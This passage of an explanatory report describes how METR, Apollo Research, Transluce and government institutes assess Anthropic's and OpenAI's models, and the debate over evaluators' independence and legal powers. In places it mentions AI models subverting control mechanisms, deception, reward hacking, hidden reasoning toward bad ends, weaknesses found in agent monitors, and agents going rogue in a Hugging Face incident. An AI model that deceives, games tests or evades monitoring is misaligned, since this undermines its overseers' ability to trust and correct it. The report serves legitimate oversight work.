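METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus.

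The employees themselves reported much larger productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

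METR based its estimate on more than the benchmarks, but readers cannot examine much of the other evidence. METR states in the opening notice of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

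Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended them in similar terms on X, according to Brinsa, who cites an Associated Press report. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

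Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would want evidence about what speeds up AI research, and spreading it could worsen the race that Amodei had warned about. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any good evidence on this subject, and Anthropic decided what to remove. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

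### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, who were to assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. METR already had some experience inside OpenAI from the Hugging Face investigation. During 2026, it had also tested internal systems for monitoring AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic and found new weaknesses in each.

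OpenAI set out common protocols for these assessments. They cover how the parties define and revise the scope of the work, the secure on-site environment, and the oversight and resolution of disputes. They also provide for discussions with employees and for attestation, presumably a formal confirmation of what staff tell the assessors. METR previously had to assume that OpenAI's assurances about its models were true. Attestation would make it clearer who was answerable for such statements, though it would not verify them independently.

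Other protocols cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, and publication, including responsible disclosure periods. These disclosure periods normally give a company time to fix a problem before an outsider makes it public. This makes sense for a security flaw, but it could delay a warning about a model already in use.

Apollo Research and Transluce announced details of their own pilots, whose terms are separate from METR's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will examine whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect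 the relevant reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo considers essential.

Transluce's pilot is shorter and narrower. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff want to know how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will report to OpenAI and the public.

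Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI said it was fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. However, OpenAI did not mention the 12 September pledge when it announced the pilot, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker promise.

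OpenAI calls the programme a "first phase", so it may widen access later. Security is also a reasonable ground for starting with limits, since each outsider with broad access is another route by which secrets could leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. A secure workspace on OpenAI's premises would reduce this kind of risk whether the assessors could see a few agreed datasets or nearly everything an employee can, so security alone does not explain why their access should be narrower than Altman promised.

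## Government institutes and the dispute over who should audit AI companies

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. It could easily be mistaken for an official inspector, since government institutes test the same companies' models and METR has ties to several governments. In describing these ties, METR mentions partnership, funding, membership and technical advice, but not testing models on a government's behalf.

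### METR's ties to governments

METR says that it is "partnering with" UK AISI and names the institute among its funders. This money doesn't come from the companies METR assesses, so it avoids the conflict of interest that METR's funding policy mainly addresses. But it gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with an institute that tests some of the same models.

In the United States, METR belongs to the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST set up the consortium in 2024 to get outside help with guidelines for testing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic joined too, so membership gives METR no authority over them. METR is also part of California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

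METR commented on three US government drafts in 2024, according to its list of updates. In June it responded to NIST's draft profile of the risks of generative AI. In September it suggested that the US AI Safety Institute expand its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, with more on how to draw out a model's full ability and make safeguards robust. In October it sent the Bureau of Industry and Security suggestions on red teaming and security for a proposed rule that would have required developers to report on advanced models and large computing clusters. These public consultations fit METR's stated aim of developing test methods that others can use, but gave it no official role.

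METR's closest tie to a regulator is its contract with the European AI Office, which pays it for technical assistance with the office's approach to assessing loss-of-control risks. METR only advises the office, but its methods could influence how the office judges OpenAI and Anthropic, because the office has real powers to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### What the institutes themselves can test

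In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to receive major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, the institute and UK AISI jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered the model's safeguards. METR assessed both models as well, so the companies were already giving several outside testers access to the same model.

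In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US institute CAISI and told it to work through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The wider US approach was still voluntary in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. One official said the top companies first had to agree on what they wanted, and that they were free to hold back their own models if they thought the situation was so dire.

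UK AISI's recent work on OpenAI's models shows the kind of access a government tester can get by agreement. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, including all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

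Disabling the safeguards stops a tester from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. This makes the result a much better estimate of what someone could do with a stolen or unprotected copy, but less informative about the public version, as UK AISI pointed out. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

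UK AISI published its report on 1 December, when both models were already on the market. It may have told OpenAI the result much earlier, but the public learned of it only after release, as with several of METR's reports. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

No British law requires developers to hand over their models, so UK AISI needs a company's consent, just as METR does. UK AISI has state funding and can draw on the government's security experts, which makes it harder to accuse of being too close to the industry. But if a company stopped cooperating, either tester would have little more than the public version of its models.

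### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September, Amodei pledged to host outside evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Within days, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic.

The argument about independence starts from METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants face stricter rules, which Gyges describes. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and a similar history between the two firms' managers would also matter. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse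 itself from assessing Anthropic under such rules.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR accepts free tokens, the main thing AI companies sell, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a less direct connection through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded ARC, METR's former parent, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

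That suspicion shouldn't count for much without evidence. The tokens are a more serious problem, because they come directly from the companies METR assesses, and METR would otherwise have to pay for them or do less research. METR discloses this, but it still benefits.

Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers whether the investigator had a spouse on the board at the time, but it probably won't satisfy anyone who thinks the whole field is too closely connected. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives hold that view of existing evaluators. Huo (2026) also notes widespread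 questions about the field's independence and the state of its science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging what its models can do. This has some merit, since the investigators who found gaps in OpenAI's transcripts had to know what to ask for, and few people do. But it supports hiring former employees, and doesn't explain why METR should share a workplace with current ones.

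Gyges is largely right about staffing. Gyges cites about 35 METR employees, only a few of whom evaluate models directly, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's small team at Anthropic could study one question in some depth, but could not have watched the company's daily conduct. METR's recent fundraising should allow it to hire, though it will compete with the companies for the same small group of experts.

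The objection about authority is harder to answer. Gyges argues that METR knows Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas nobody can opt out of legally required oversight. Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The terms Anthropic announced a month later gave it no veto over METR's findings, but this improved only METR's freedom to publish.

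Gyges also faults METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison. But METR has fairly consistently denied that its work is formal oversight, from *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gyges's criticism is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that METR resembles a bank supervisor than to the work METR says it does.

### What voluntary reviews have achieved

The best defence of that work is that it has changed what companies publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR asked the company to complete an assurance checklist, like the one it had used for GPT-5, and followed up in writing and in interviews. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much training might have affected the model's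 written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

METR compared the full report with the version Anthropic planned to publish and found the redactions reasonable. It considered their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden information about differences between its models, and the company added details to the public report.

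An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" reasoning towards bad ends without writing it down, so the company's tests might not reveal it. METR thought this unlikely. Raising an objection like this takes a specialist, which is a good reason to involve METR even if a more independent body has the final say.

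The pilot review covered the easiest case, a cooperative company. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the process.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, says that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the study's process. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without METR announcing it. An auditor with legal authority would have no reason to offer that. The companies did not get to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions after they commented.

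### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and contributed to its Hugging Face report, thinks much of the discussion about auditors is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it, and that neither exists yet for loss of control. Companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on those benchmarks.

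Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgments.

Publishing evidence would also let companies learn from one another, which they struggle to do privately for social and legal reasons. It would let outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast than company staff do, help set standards. It would also make weak or overly friendly evaluators easier to identify. This last benefit partly answers Gyges, because an evaluator's friendships matter less if anyone can check the evidence.

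Cotra accepts that companies will redact some material and that evaluators have limited time. For example, METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the report about as well as its authors. Readers were much less able to interpret METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic. METR's independence matters most in cases like this, where readers cannot check the evidence.

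In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that public transparency cannot be enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They propose that outside professional auditors with deep, secure access verify companies' claims and assess their practices against set standards. They also define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can establish, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

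The two proposals differ mainly on what has to come first, since Cotra also wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Auditors could check now, without waiting for the science, whether a company followed its own security policy, reported its incidents or gave an evaluator every relevant record. But an audit that certified a model as safe from loss of control would, at present, give people more confidence than the evidence supports. Published assurance levels would help modestly with the November problem, because readers would know how thoroughly someone had checked the redacted evidence, even though they still couldn't see it.

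### What legal powers would add

METR's own proposals put more weight on disclosure and investigation than on a general power to audit. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do. At the same hearing, the head of Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

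METR has been more specific about serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR wants companies to track cases of agents misbehaving, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which it could do with the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

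A federal investigator could make such access compulsory. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. The Senate hearing gave a small example of what happens without compulsion. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear. However, a federal investigator would act mostly after something had gone wrong.

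Hawley also wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful even about things auditors don't check. The public would learn little from it about dangers that had not yet caused harm.

A bill from a bipartisan group of six House members deals more directly with who audits AI companies. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Accreditation could resolve Gyges's complaint about independence if it came with strict rules on social and financial ties. Accreditation could also exclude METR or force it to change how it works.

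OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company could have given its own assessors stronger rights without waiting for Congress, but a law would also bind its competitors, which a voluntary pledge cannot do.

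Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How independent the audits are will depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditors. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, since METR published summaries of its tests on three new Anthropic models in about ten weeks in autumn 2026.

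The European Commission already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company can't simply ask the Commission to leave, which solves a problem METR can't solve for itself. The Commission will still need people who can interpret what it finds, and METR's advice to the European AI Office could help with that.

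It is less clear whether these powers apply to models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission might have had no power over most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.
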